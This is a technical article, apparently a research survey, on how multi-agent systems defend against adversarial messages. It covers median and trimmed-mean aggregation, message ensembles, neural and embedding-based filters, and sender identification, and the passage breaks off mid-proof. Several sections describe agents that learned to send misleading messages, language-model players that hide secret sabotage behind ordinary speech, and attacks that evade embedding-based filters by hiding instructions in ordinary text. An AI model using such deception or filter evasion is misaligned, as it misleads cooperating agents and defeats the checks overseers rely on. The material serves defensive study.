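# Defending multi-agent systems against adversarial messages: treating them as noise or identifying the sender

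## The defender's problem and what each defence assumes

A multi-agent system is a group of separate decision-makers, such as robots, trading programs or language models with tools, whose outputs affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in language-model teams, defines such a system as having at least two participants that can influence each other through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. The participants may run on the same underlying model if they interact as separate participants.

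Most multi-agent systems depend on messages between agents, so a single agent that sends false or manipulative ones can mislead the rest. The defender, who designs the receiving agents or the system around them, can respond in two broad ways. A noise-based defence treats bad messages as a disturbance and limits their effect without recording who sent them. The alternative is to identify the sender, either by scoring each sender's past reliability or by inferring what kind of agent it is. The choice depends heavily on which approach's assumptions the defender can rely on.

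### Why agents exchange messages

Agents communicate because each sees only part of the environment. *When to Communicate* (2026) explains that this leads them to different beliefs about it, and that a message lets one agent resolve another's uncertainty. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) sets up a small version of the problem. Six simulated drones hover over a picture 32 pixels square. Each sees a patch nine pixels square, and they pool what they see to decide whether the picture shows an aeroplane or a car.

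Language-model agents face the same difficulty. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave five agents fragments of a story in which people move an object from place to place, and asked where the object ended up. No agent saw every move, but the fragments together contained enough information to answer. Before the agents communicated, more than 75% of their votes were "unknown". After testimony and three rounds of discussion, honest groups reached a majority for the right location in 72.50% of 360 runs. When one agent that had seen the final move lied about it, the figure fell to 14.17%, even though a second, honest witness to that move took part in every run.

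A follow-up with GPT-5.5, one of the three models, separates the harm of a lie from the harm of missing evidence. The remaining four agents found the truth in 93 of 120 stories when the key witness left without contributing anything, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony before leaving. A receiver that could have ignored the liar would have lost very little.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that information is a strategic asset. Agents with a common goal mainly struggle with limits on time and bandwidth, but when their interests differ, a sender can gain by misleading the receiver. Their example is a used-car seller who knows more about the car than the buyer does. Honest sellers suffer too, because the buyer cannot take a true report at face value. Defenders face a similar problem with false exclusion, which means ignoring or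 removing an honest sender because the defence judged it adversarial.

An adversarial message is one chosen to make receivers act in a way that serves the sender or harms the group. It doesn't have to contain a false statement. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies three things as deception: stating falsehoods, hiding information, and speaking in a way that encourages a false belief.

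### A self-interested agent that learned to mislead

Agents can learn to lie without being programmed to. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) showed this with agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agents move on a grid and send messages to others within range. Each message is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the sender's local view. The receiver's network combines the incoming lists and picks a move.

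The agents had three tasks:

- **Coverage:** six agents try to visit every free cell of an obstacle-filled grid, and an agent earns a reward for entering a cell that no agent has yet covered.
- **Split coverage:** six agents start in the left half of a grid, and only cells in the right half earn rewards. A one-cell gap connects the halves.
- **Path planning:** sixteen agents head for separate goals in a warehouse-like layout where no two can share a cell. An agent earns a reward for every time step it spends on its goal.

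Training began with a fully cooperative team, whose learning rule reinforced actions that raised the other agents' rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained only that agent, holding the team's behaviour fixed. Its parameters θⁿ followed the gradient

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^{j}(a^{j}\mid z)\, A^{n}(s)\Big].$$

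Here πʲ is the probability that agent *j* takes action aʲ given the agents' observations z, and Aⁿ measures how much better than expected the self-interested agent did. The sum runs over every agent, and a teammate's action depends partly on the messages it receives. The rule therefore strengthens any messages that lead teammates to act in ways that increase the sender's reward, even though it contains no term for deceiving anyone or harming the team.

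The table gives the cooperative agents' average return over 100 test episodes.

| Task | Team alone, with messages | Team alone, no messages | Self-interested agent present but silent | Self-interested agent sending messages | Team after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

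The silent condition separates the effect of greedy movement from that of misleading messages. In path planning, the team lost about one point when the self-interested agent was silent and about twenty when it could send messages. Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 112% in path planning, 128% in coverage and 229% in split coverage. The misled teams also averaged less than teams with no messages, although in split coverage the difference is well within the spread between episodes.

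Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the cooperative agents' messages until it could reconstruct the sender's view from them. When they applied it to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced false maps of the cells that agent had covered and false goal locations. Because the decoder had learned the team's own encoding, its output shows how the team's networks would interpret those messages.

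Two further results limit the finding. Manipulation emerged only when the agents competed for the same limited rewards. When the experimenters put the self-interested agent in a separate half of the grid, its messages made no difference to anyone's return. The large losses also depended on the team's behaviour being fixed. Once the team resumed training alongside the self-interested agent, it recovered most of its loss, and the self-interested agent's return in coverage dropped from 103.7 to 32.9. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work. The large losses therefore apply to receivers that cannot adapt while an adversary studies them, which describes many deployed systems but not all.

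### Error, malfunction and manipulation

A wrong message can have three sources. Random error comes from an honest sender's imprecision or a noisy channel, and it scatters reports around the truth. A malfunction is a fault in the sender, such as a stuck sensor, that can unintentionally push every report in the same direction. In deliberate manipulation, the sender chooses a message for its effect on the receiver. Engineers often call an agent Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily because of either malfunction or manipulation.

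The difference matters because a manipulator can adapt to the defence. Mitchell and colleagues classify bad senders by how much they know. A *faulty* sender pursues no goal. A *naive* one manipulates without knowing that anyone is checking. A *cautious* one suspects a check and keeps its messages within the range that honest agents normally produce. An *omniscient* one knows the exact check and optimises against it. Because an honest agent could have sent the same message as a cautious sender, one message is often not enough to tell them apart.

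A manipulator can similarly hide behind ordinary language. In *Even More Deception* (2026), Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues had eight language-model players play Werewolf, a party game in which a village team tries to find hidden werewolves. They secretly changed one player's objective, for example by having a villager work for the werewolves. The altered players' private reasoning formed distinct clusters by objective, but their public statements overlapped heavily with those of loyal players. Asking the other players whether someone might have deviated helped little. As *SentinelNet* (2025) describes, an agent hijacked by an outside attacker through prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the agent reads) keeps its model and tools and can also pass for a normal participant.

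Detecting a fault may not reveal which agent caused it. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) shows that if the network delivers messages reliably and a receiver rejects a message for having an invalid digital signature, at least one of the two agents must be malicious. The sender may have sent a malformed message, or the receiver may be making a false accusation, and an auditor would need a trusted witness to every exchange to know which. The paper proposes flagging the link between the two agents and waiting for more evidence. Over time, a malicious agent repeatedly appears in flagged links, while honest agents build up clean exchanges with their other partners.

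### Types and beliefs

Waiting helps only if the receiver has a way to add up evidence. Game theory provides one through the idea of a type, a hidden property that governs an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cooperative or adversarial. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) traces the idea to John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games in which players are unsure about one another. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible action.

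A receiver starts with a prior belief, the probability it gives each type before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior belief by multiplying each type's prior by the probability that an agent of that type would have produced the observed behaviour, then rescaling so the results add up to one. Suppose a receiver gives a sender a 10% chance of being adversarial, then sees a message that adversarial agents send three times as often as honest ones. The posterior is 0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 25%. A second independent message of the same kind raises it to 50%, and a third to 75%. If both types send the message equally often, the belief stays at 10% however many such messages arrive.

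A defence can use Bayes' rule without tracking senders. Mitchell and colleagues have each receiver consider whether a message is true, a plausible lie or an implausible lie. The receiver compares the message with what nearby agents report and uses the posterior probability that it is true as its weight. The senders are anonymous and each calculation covers a single instant, so nothing the receiver concludes about a sender carries over to the next round. The method therefore counts as a noise-based defence.

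### What each defence has to assume

Noise-based defences include robust aggregation, which combines messages by a rule such as the median, and message filters, which reject, repair or down-weight abnormal content. These defences need a limit on either the number of bad senders or the amount of distortion. The consensus methods that Mitchell and colleagues review, for example, carry guarantees only up to some maximum number of bad senders, and only when the network has enough redundant connections. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) describes an attack on a team's communications partly by how many messages the attacker alters and how far it may shift them.

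Yang and colleagues note that in open systems agents can join, or create further agents, during a run, so the malicious fraction can change. This makes it hard to guarantee a limit on that fraction. A claim to withstand some fraction of malicious agents is therefore incomplete until the system has rules for who counts as a participant.

Reputation needs each sender to keep one identity across rounds, and that identity must be hard to replace, because otherwise a bad record can't be tied to anyone. It also needs later evidence of who was right, which can be the truth itself, if it comes out, or the sender's conduct. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) uses conduct, in the coverage environment of Blumenkamp and Prorok. Each agent begins by trusting all the others fully. It then checks whether a neighbour's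 next move is roughly what it would have done itself, had it seen what the neighbour reported seeing, and adjusts its trust accordingly. The method assumes that cooperative agents share a policy, or can consult one another's, and that a third party can verify where each agent is.

Type inference requires identifiability, which means that different types produce different distributions of observable behaviour. Albrecht and colleagues give an example of two types that cooperate for as long as their partner does and differ only in how readily they retaliate. A partner that always cooperates cannot tell them apart. Inference also depends on which behaviour the receiver can observe. In the Werewolf games, sabotage showed up clearly in the altered players' secret votes but hardly at all in their speech. The receiver must also have the true type, or something close to it, on its list of candidates.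 To gather evidence about one sender over many rounds, it needs persistent identities, as a reputation system does.

### The running example

A small numerical case makes it possible to compare the defences on equal terms. In each round, seven senders report a quantity whose true value is 10. Six are honest, and their errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of their reports fall between 9 and 11. The seventh has the same random error but always adds 0.5. Writing *x* for a report and *e* for the random error, which is independent across senders and rounds:

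- honest sender: *x* = 10 + *e*
- biased sender: *x* = 10.5 + *e*

The receiver has to estimate the quantity from the seven reports without knowing which sender is biased, and it learns the true value after the round ends. The value stays at 10 only to keep the arithmetic simple, and the receiver may not assume that it will stay constant.

This set-up makes the defender's task easier. Only one sender in seven is biased, and its distortion is fixed and small. Every sender keeps its label from round to round, the receiver always learns the truth, and the two types of sender have different average reports. The biased sender never reacts to how the receiver treats it.

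## Limiting bad messages without tracking the sender

Suppose the seven reports in one round of the running example are 8.7, 9.3, 9.8, 10.0, 10.2, 10.9 and 11.1. Their mean and median are both 10.0. If the sender of the 9.3 reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 23.0, while the median rises only to 10.2. Using the median protects the receiver without it having to work out who sent the 100, and would protect it equally well if the number came from a broken sensor.

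### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A mean weights every report equally, so one sender can move it any distance by reporting an extreme enough number. The median is the middle report when all seven are sorted. If the other six reports are fixed, the median stays between 10.0 and 10.2 whatever number the seventh sender picks. Three bad senders could push it as far as the lowest or highest honest report. Four would be a majority and could put it anywhere.

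Messages are often lists of numbers rather than single values. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) describes one such case, where many machines train a shared model by sending proposed updates to a central server, and sets out the standard rules for combining the updates. Below, *n* is the number of messages, *b* is the number of bad ones the defender allows for, and [x]ⱼ is the *j*-th number in message x.

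The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each position in the list separately:

$$[\mathrm{Median}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j=\mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_j,\dots,[x_n]_j\big)$$

The trimmed mean sorts the values in each position, drops the *b* lowest and the *b* highest, and averages the rest. Writing $[x]_{j,(i)}$ for the *i*-th smallest value in position *j*:

$$[\mathrm{Trimmed}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j=\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b}[x]_{j,(i)}$$

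Krum does no averaging. It scores each message by its total squared distance to the *n* − *b* − 2 messages nearest to it, and returns the message with the lowest score:

$$\mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\arg\min_{x_i}\ \min_{|S|=n-b-2}\ \sum_{l\in S}\lVert x_i-x_l\rVert^2$$

With *b* = 1, the trimmed mean of the reports that include the 100 is 10.4, and Krum returns 10.2. Krum compares every pair of messages, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of messages, while the computation for the median grows roughly in proportion to that number.

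None of these rules does much about the biased sender in the running example, because adding 0.5 to its reports leaves them well within the range of honest reports. The next section covers what happens when the sender does this in every round.

### A vote over small subsets of messages

An agent run by a neural network needs to choose an action, and the separate numbers in a learned message may mean nothing on their own. A coordinate-wise median of such messages could be a message that no honest agent would ever send. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, take the vote over actions instead. Their method, the Ablated Message Ensemble, works as follows:

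1. During training, with no attacker present, the agent learns to act on its own history plus *k* messages picked at random from those it receives.
2. In deployment, the agent forms every possible subset of *k* messages.
3. It runs the same trained policy on each subset, which gives one proposed action per subset.
4. If the actions are discrete, such as "move north", it takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median in each coordinate.

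The method works when most subsets are clean, meaning that they contain no bad message. If an agent receives *m* messages and *b* of them are bad, there are $\binom{m}{k}$ subsets in total, and $\binom{m-b}{k}$ of them draw only on good messages. Clean subsets are therefore a majority when

$$\binom{m-b}{k}>\frac12\binom{m}{k}.$$

Dividing both sides by the total gives the chance that *k* random picks all miss the bad messages:

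$$\frac{m-b}{m}\times\frac{m-b-1}{m-1}\times\cdots\times\frac{m-b-k+1}{m-k+1}>\frac12.$$

Each additional message in the subset multiplies the left side by another fraction below one, so larger subsets are less likely to be clean. When *k* = 1, the condition requires only that fewer than half the messages be bad, so at least one value of *k* works whenever that is true. The table gives the clean share for some small teams.

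| Messages received | Bad messages | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 86% | 71% | 57% |
| 7 | 2 | 71% | 48% | 29% |
| 8 | 2 | 75% | 54% | 36% |
| 8 | 3 | 63% | 36% | 18% |
| 9 | 2 | 78% | 58% | 42% |
| 9 | 3 | 67% | 42% | 24% |

In the running example, suppose the "action" for a pair of reports is their average. The seven reports form 21 pairs, six of which contain the report of 100. The other 15 pairs have averages between 9.25 and 11.0, and the median of all 21 averages is 10.45.

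For continuous actions, the guarantee holds because if more than half of a set of numbers lie in some interval, so does their median. The chosen action therefore lies, in every coordinate, within the range that clean subsets propose. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this range can contain unsafe actions. If the clean subsets propose driving speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, a speed in between is probably safe, but if half propose steering left around an obstacle and half propose steering right, an action in between could hit it.

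They also bound the loss of long-run reward. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected return from state *s* when the policy acts on random honest subsets, and let the left side be the ensemble's return under the worst attack:

$$\min_{\text{attacks}}\tilde V(s)\ \ge\ V(s)-\frac{\varepsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the clean range, ε_P is the largest difference in where those actions lead, V_max is the largest possible return in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. The bound is useful only if clean subsets nearly agree. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies any disagreement by 100.

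For discrete actions, the agent can check at every step whether the winning action has more votes than there are contaminated subsets. With eight messages, two bad ones and *k* = 2, there are 28 − 15 = 13 contaminated pairs, so an action with 14 votes must have at least one from a clean pair. If the condition holds at every step, the total reward is no lower than the worst the policy could have earned on random honest subsets. This guarantee is weak, because an action can meet the condition with only one clean pair's vote, even if every other clean pair voted for something else.

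Sun and colleagues tested the ensemble in two simulated tasks. In one, nine agents look for food of their own colour and tell one another what they have seen. In the other, ten distributors stock three products and share the demand they observe. The attacker altered messages to one victim, either by following simple rules, such as reporting the most popular product as the least popular, or by learning through trial and error which messages harmed the victim most. The agents used *k* = 2, the largest value that the condition allows for two bad messages in teams of these sizes.

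With the ensemble, the victim earned about as much with one or two bad messages as with none. Undefended agents and agents trained against a learned attacker both lost heavily, and under strong attacks they sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. The ensemble also did better than both with three bad messages, when clean pairs are a minority and the guarantee no longer applies.

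Part of this robustness probably comes from reading fewer messages. When Sun and colleagues had the agents in the food task draw just one random pair at each step, with no vote, the victim still did far better under attack than an undefended agent. Raising *k* gave agents more information and higher rewards when there was no attack, but made them easier to mislead.

The guarantee holds whichever messages the attacker alters, which matters because some messages help an attacker much more than others. Standen and colleagues point out that the messages used in earlier attacks were chosen arbitrarily. Their attacker knows the victim's network completely and alters messages in transit. It calculates how strongly a small change in each number of each incoming message would affect the attack's objective, adds up the absolute values for each message, and alters the messages with the highest totals.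 It uses the same totals to choose which agent to mislead and when.

Across 30 scenarios in navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks, this attack was the most damaging in half, and in those it was on average 42% more effective than the rival attacks. That figure doesn't measure lost team reward. Ranking messages did at least as much harm as picking them at random in almost every scenario. Some teams scored better under attack than without it, so Standen and colleagues doubt that those teams were well trained. Even so, a defence tested only against arbitrarily chosen messages may look stronger than it is. That caution applies to the ensemble's good results against three bad messages, for which it has no guarantee.

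### Early message filters

A message filter evaluates each message by its content, whereas voting treats all messages alike. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers developed several filters for small teams of reinforcement-learning agents. The filters differ mainly in what they compare each message with.

The filter of Mitchell and colleagues, described in the previous section, compares each message with neighbours' reports and weights it by the probability that it is true. A message contains a compressed description of the sender's view and a stated uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how quantities at nearby points vary together, predicts how similar two agents' descriptions should be from their relative positions. To weight a sender's message, the receiver considers different combinations of truthful and lying neighbours, calculates how well each combination explains all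 the messages together, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which that sender is truthful.

Fitting this model requires only honest observations and agents' positions, with no examples of attacks. Mitchell and colleagues then set its sensitivity so that honest messages received an average weight of 0.9. The table shows how accurately six drones, at most one of them bad, told aeroplanes from cars. Guessing would score 50%. The columns follow the previous section's grades of adversary, from a faulty sender to an omniscient one that optimises against the exact check in use. A dash marks a combination that Mitchell and colleagues did not list separately.

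| Check on messages | No bad sender | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | – |
| Reject messages with very large values | 72.0% | 71.4% | 72.3% | 56.3% | – |
| Judge each message by itself | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – | 54.0% |
| Compare neighbours' messages | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

Even a crude limit on size stops the naive adversary, which doesn't know that anyone is checking. It does almost nothing against the cautious adversary, whose messages stay within the normal range. Comparing neighbours catches the cautious adversary too, because a plausible description of the wrong place conflicts with what nearby drones see. The omniscient adversary still gets through: without the filter, its attack raised the team's classification loss, a measure of error, by 34%, and the filter removed only 15% of that increase.

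Mitchell and colleagues argue that a filter that leaves honest teams almost unaffected cannot reliably catch an adversary that can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. They think a filter should be judged by the damage done by the worst attack that can get past it. Their filter still helps by that test, since the strongest attack on an unfiltered team raised the team's loss by 578%.

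The filter also depends on correctly setting the maximum number of bad senders. In a team of eight with two cautious adversaries, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two and 57.8% when it allowed for only one. With three adversaries and a filter that allowed for two, accuracy was 53.6%, close to guessing.

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, tried to repair bad messages instead of discarding them. A detector network estimates the probability that each message needs repair, and a reconstructor network estimates what the sender would originally have said in the flagged messages. Training both networks requires attacked messages, their original versions, and labels marking which messages are malicious. This data is easy to produce in a simulator but hard to collect from a real attacker.

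The filter restored much of the performance lost to attacks in three communication systems. In a simulated traffic junction, the attack cut the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2% on the easy map, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. On the hard map, the attack cut the rate from 94.9% to 88.8% and the filter raised it to 93.2%, but the last two figures have margins of seven or eight points, so the recovery there is uncertain. In a pursuit game, the attack reduced the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another, and the filter brought it back close to its normal level. The filter needed both networks. Performance was poor when Xue and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with random messages, or when they repaired a randomly chosen agent's messages instead of those the detector flagged.

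These attacks were well suited to repair because the attacker added a learned distortion to the honest message and was penalized for moving far from the original, so much of the honest content could survive. If an attacker replaces the message entirely, there may be nothing left to recover. The filter had also trained against one fixed attacker, and a later section describes what happens when the attacker adapts.

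Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, compare a message with what the receiver itself knows. An agent that has searched a location and found nothing has good reason to doubt a message that the target is there. Their system, ADMAC, first scores each possible action from the agent's own observations and memory. Each incoming message *m*ⱼ then adds or subtracts from those scores, multiplied by a reliability weight *w*ⱼ between 0 and 1:

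$$v=f_{\text{own}}(h)+\sum_j w_j\,f_{\text{msg}}(o,m_j).$$

Here *h* is the agent's memory, *o* is its current observation, and *v* is the list of final scores, which the agent converts into probabilities of choosing each action. Because each message enters as a separate term, lowering a message's weight steadily reduces how much it shifts the agent towards the action that its term scores highest.

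A separate network estimates the weights. Yu and colleagues trained it on about 300,000 labelled examples, including honest messages, random ones and ones optimised to mislead. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. The label therefore measures how useful a message is for the decision, which is what matters to the receiver. But an altered message can count as reliable and an honest one as unreliable, so the label is weak evidence of whether the sender is honest.

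In three tasks with five agents each, ADMAC had the best overall results under four kinds of attack, ahead of the message ensemble and agents trained under attack. A hypothetical version whose estimator never made a mistake did better still, so errors in judging reliability account for much of the remaining loss. Those errors are most likely when a message contains something only its sender knows, because the receiver has nothing to check it against.

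### Filters for language-model teams

Language-model agents send text, so embedding-based filters first use a text encoder to turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers. Messages with similar content get similar embeddings. The filters then look for embeddings that seem out of place given the other messages and who talks to whom, and remove the suspicious messages or agents. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) tested two of these filters, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN. GUARDIAN also models how messages change between rounds, so it is a borderline case among defences that keep no record of senders.

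The weakness that Zhang and colleagues identify comes partly from the distances between message embeddings. Suppose a filter accepts every message that scores zero or more, all honest messages score at least γ (here a safety margin, unrelated to the discount above), and the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between embeddings. Any message within γ/*L* of an honest one then scores at least zero and is accepted, whatever instructions it contains. If the attacks in the training data look very different from honest messages, training can produce a large γ, and so a wide region around each honest message in which the filter accepts everything. A filter that performs very well against blatant attacks can therefore still be easy to evade with messages whose embeddings are close to those of honest ones.

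To test this, they placed an attacker in teams that discussed questions over several rounds and settled on an answer. The blatant attacker, used in earlier studies, argued openly for a wrong answer. Other attackers moved towards the wrong answer gradually, hid a short instruction in otherwise ordinary text, or provoked disagreement so that honest messages also became more varied. The table gives accuracy on academic multiple-choice questions for agents running Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its last column shows results for the confidence filter, which Zhang and colleagues propose as an alternative.

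| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Blatant | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Gradual | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Hidden in ordinary text | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Provoked disagreement | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

G-Safeguard doubled accuracy against the blatant attacker. But when the attacker hid its instruction in ordinary text, the team did worse with either embedding-based filter than with no defence. A filter can cause this by missing the attacker and removing honest messages.

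G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN did help agents running Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, raising average accuracy under the three subtler attacks from 80.6% with no defence to 89.3% and 87.1% respectively. All the models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the exact accuracies are weak evidence of how teams of leading models would perform, but the geometric argument does not depend on model size.

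The confidence filter measures how spread out a language model's next-word probabilities are at the most uncertain points in a message. It then withholds uncertain messages or attaches a confidence score for the receiver to consider. Its results were better, but the comparison favours it because the attackers tried to keep their embeddings close to honest ones and did not try to appear confident. The defender also needs the word probabilities from the sender's model, and an agent run by an outside party may not supply them truthfully.

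Both signals weaken as the discussion goes on. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each one separated attackers from honest agents under the subtler attacks. Without filtering, the embedding score fell from 0.60 in the first round to 0.50 in the third, and the confidence score fell from 0.83 to 0.55. On the scale normally used for detectors, 0.5 is no better than chance. Honest agents read the attacker's claims and repeat them, so their messages come to resemble the attacker's. The repeated claims also give honest agents conflicting information, which makes them less confident. When the confidence filter removed messages from the start, the confidence score was still 0.75 in the third round.

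The speed of this decline depends on who can talk to whom. In a chain, where each agent passes messages to the next, the filter's signal first fell below the researchers' threshold in the third round, and the attacker got its chosen answer in 18% of cases. When every agent could read every other, the signal was already below the threshold in the first round, and the attacker succeeded in 48%. If a filter starts only after a few rounds of open discussion, the honest agents may already be repeating the lie.

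### The cost when nobody attacks

All these defences treat unusual messages as somewhat suspect, but honest messages can be unusual too. The loss of accuracy is small when honest errors are symmetrical and cluster around the truth. With seven honest senders in the running example, the median's typical error is about 0.46, compared with 0.38 for the mean.

The median and Krum can have large errors even when every report is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which each honest report is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the true average is 0. With an odd number of reports, the median is always +1 or −1. Krum's output is too, because Krum always returns one of the reports. Both are therefore wrong by 1 every time, and collecting more reports doesn't help. The plain mean of seven such reports is within 0.43 of the true average 7/8 of the time.

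Skewed data cause a similar problem. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a distribution of values above 1 in which rare large values raise the average. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26, so a receiver that uses the median to estimate the mean converges on the wrong number as reports accumulate.

Their Theorem I generalises these examples to training. On some simple optimisation problems with noise of bounded variance, ordinary averaging reaches the best solution, while the coordinate-wise median and Krum almost surely do not. The same is true of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. This holds for any number of participants, even if all of them are honest.

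Karimireddy and colleagues showed this effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. They gave 16 honest machines a collection in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. The two most common classes made up 75% of the images and produced most of the updates in any round. Training with the median, the geometric median or Krum never exceeded 75% accuracy, because these rules kept discarding what the machines had learned about the other eight classes. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75%, because it drops only a fixed number of extreme values and averages the rest. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the median and Krum adequate for standard image tasks in which each machine averages over many examples, since the noise is then close to normally distributed.

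Discarding messages that differ from the rest is especially harmful in teams that divide up a task, because each member is supposed to know something the others don't. Mitchell and colleagues replaced the summing of messages with a median in a team of six honest agents exploring a grid. By the time a perfect team would have finished, the agents had covered 51% of the area, compared with about 71% when messages were summed and 46% with no communication, so the median removed most of the benefit of communicating. The researchers' own filter, which allows for differences between reports from different places, had almost no effect on the team's performance.

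The message ensemble has the same problem. Yu and colleagues found that it performed poorly even without an attack, because following the consensus prevents an agent from acting on information that only one teammate has. In Yan and colleagues' story task, most agents at first voted "unknown", so a consensus taken before discussion would have ignored the few agents who saw where the object went.

In language-model teams, honest disagreement can look like an attack. When the attacker hid its instruction in ordinary text, Zhang and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.156 between its messages and honest ones, compared with 0.162 between honest agents who favoured different answers. A filter strict enough to block that attacker by distance alone would probably block honest dissenters too.

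## Why repeated small lies do not average out

In the running example, the biased sender's extra 0.5 shifts the mean of the seven reports by 0.5/7, or about 0.07, in every round. Nobody would notice this in one round, because random errors alone typically move the mean by 0.38. The bias also shifts the median by about 0.07 on average, because the biased sender's report is the middle one in roughly one round out of seven.

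Random errors are independent, so the high ones and the low ones tend to cancel when the receiver averages over many rounds. After *T* rounds, the typical random error in the average is 0.38/√*T*. The shift of 0.07 stays the same, because the sender chose errors that all point the same way. The two are equal after 28 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds the shift is six times the random error. The shift matters even more if the receiver adds up its estimates, as a robot does when it calculates its position from reports of its speed. Over 1,000 rounds, the random errors typically add up to about 12 and the shift to about 71.

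In what researchers call a time-coupled attack, each distortion is too small to notice in one round, but the distortions push in the same direction over many rounds.

### What names add

Suppose the receiver keeps a separate average of each sender's errors. After *n* rounds, the random part of one sender's average has a standard error of 1/√*n*, while the biased sender's average stays near 0.5. It reaches three standard errors, a common threshold for taking a deviation seriously, when

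$$\frac{0.5}{1/\sqrt{n}}=3,\qquad\text{so } n=36.$$

Now remove the names, so that the receiver can only pool all 7*n* errors. The pooled average has a smaller standard error, 1/√(7*n*), but the bias in it is also smaller, at 0.5/7:

$$\frac{0.5/7}{1/\sqrt{7n}}=3,\qquad\text{so } n=252.$$

After 252 rounds without sender names, the receiver learns that someone is lying, but not who. The number of rounds needed without names equals the number needed with names multiplied by the number of senders. With one biased sender among 100, the receiver would still need 36 rounds with names, but 3,600 without them.

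These are the rounds at which the *expected* deviation reaches the threshold, but the actual deviation will vary by chance. The receiver may also exclude an honest sender by mistake. At round 36, there is about a 0.8% chance that at least one of the six honest senders is three standard errors too high, and the risk of a false exclusion is higher if the receiver checks after every round.

Even if the receiver never learned the true value, it could compare each named sender's average with the average of the other six. After 42 rounds, the biased sender's average would differ from the others' by three standard errors. The receiver could not detect the lie from the pooled average alone, because a true value of 10.07 would explain that average equally well.

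### A limit on methods that ignore names

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this result for distributed training. In each round, every worker sends the server a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if its parameters changed slightly. An honest worker's gradient is right on average but has random noise with variance at most σ². A fraction δ of the workers is bad and may send anything.

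A method is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when someone shuffles the messages among the workers, differently in each round. The median and Krum qualify because they use only the current round's messages and ignore who sent them. A method that also uses messages from past rounds can qualify too, as the pooled average does.

Their Theorem II states that for any such method there is a training problem on which, after *t* rounds,

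$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde x_t)]-f(x^\star)\ \ge\ \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right).$$

The left side is how much worse the method's answer is, on average, than the best possible one. On the right, μ is the problem's strong convexity, a measure of how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and Ω means "at least some constant times". The bound contains no *t*, so further rounds do not reduce it. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log *t*) bad workers, which is 32 for a run of 1,000 rounds, so it doesn't cover one liar among seven, although the error in that case has the same cause.

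The proof constructs two situations that look identical without the workers' names. In this example, 600 workers train a single parameter, *x*. Up to 36 of them may be bad, and σ = μ = 1.

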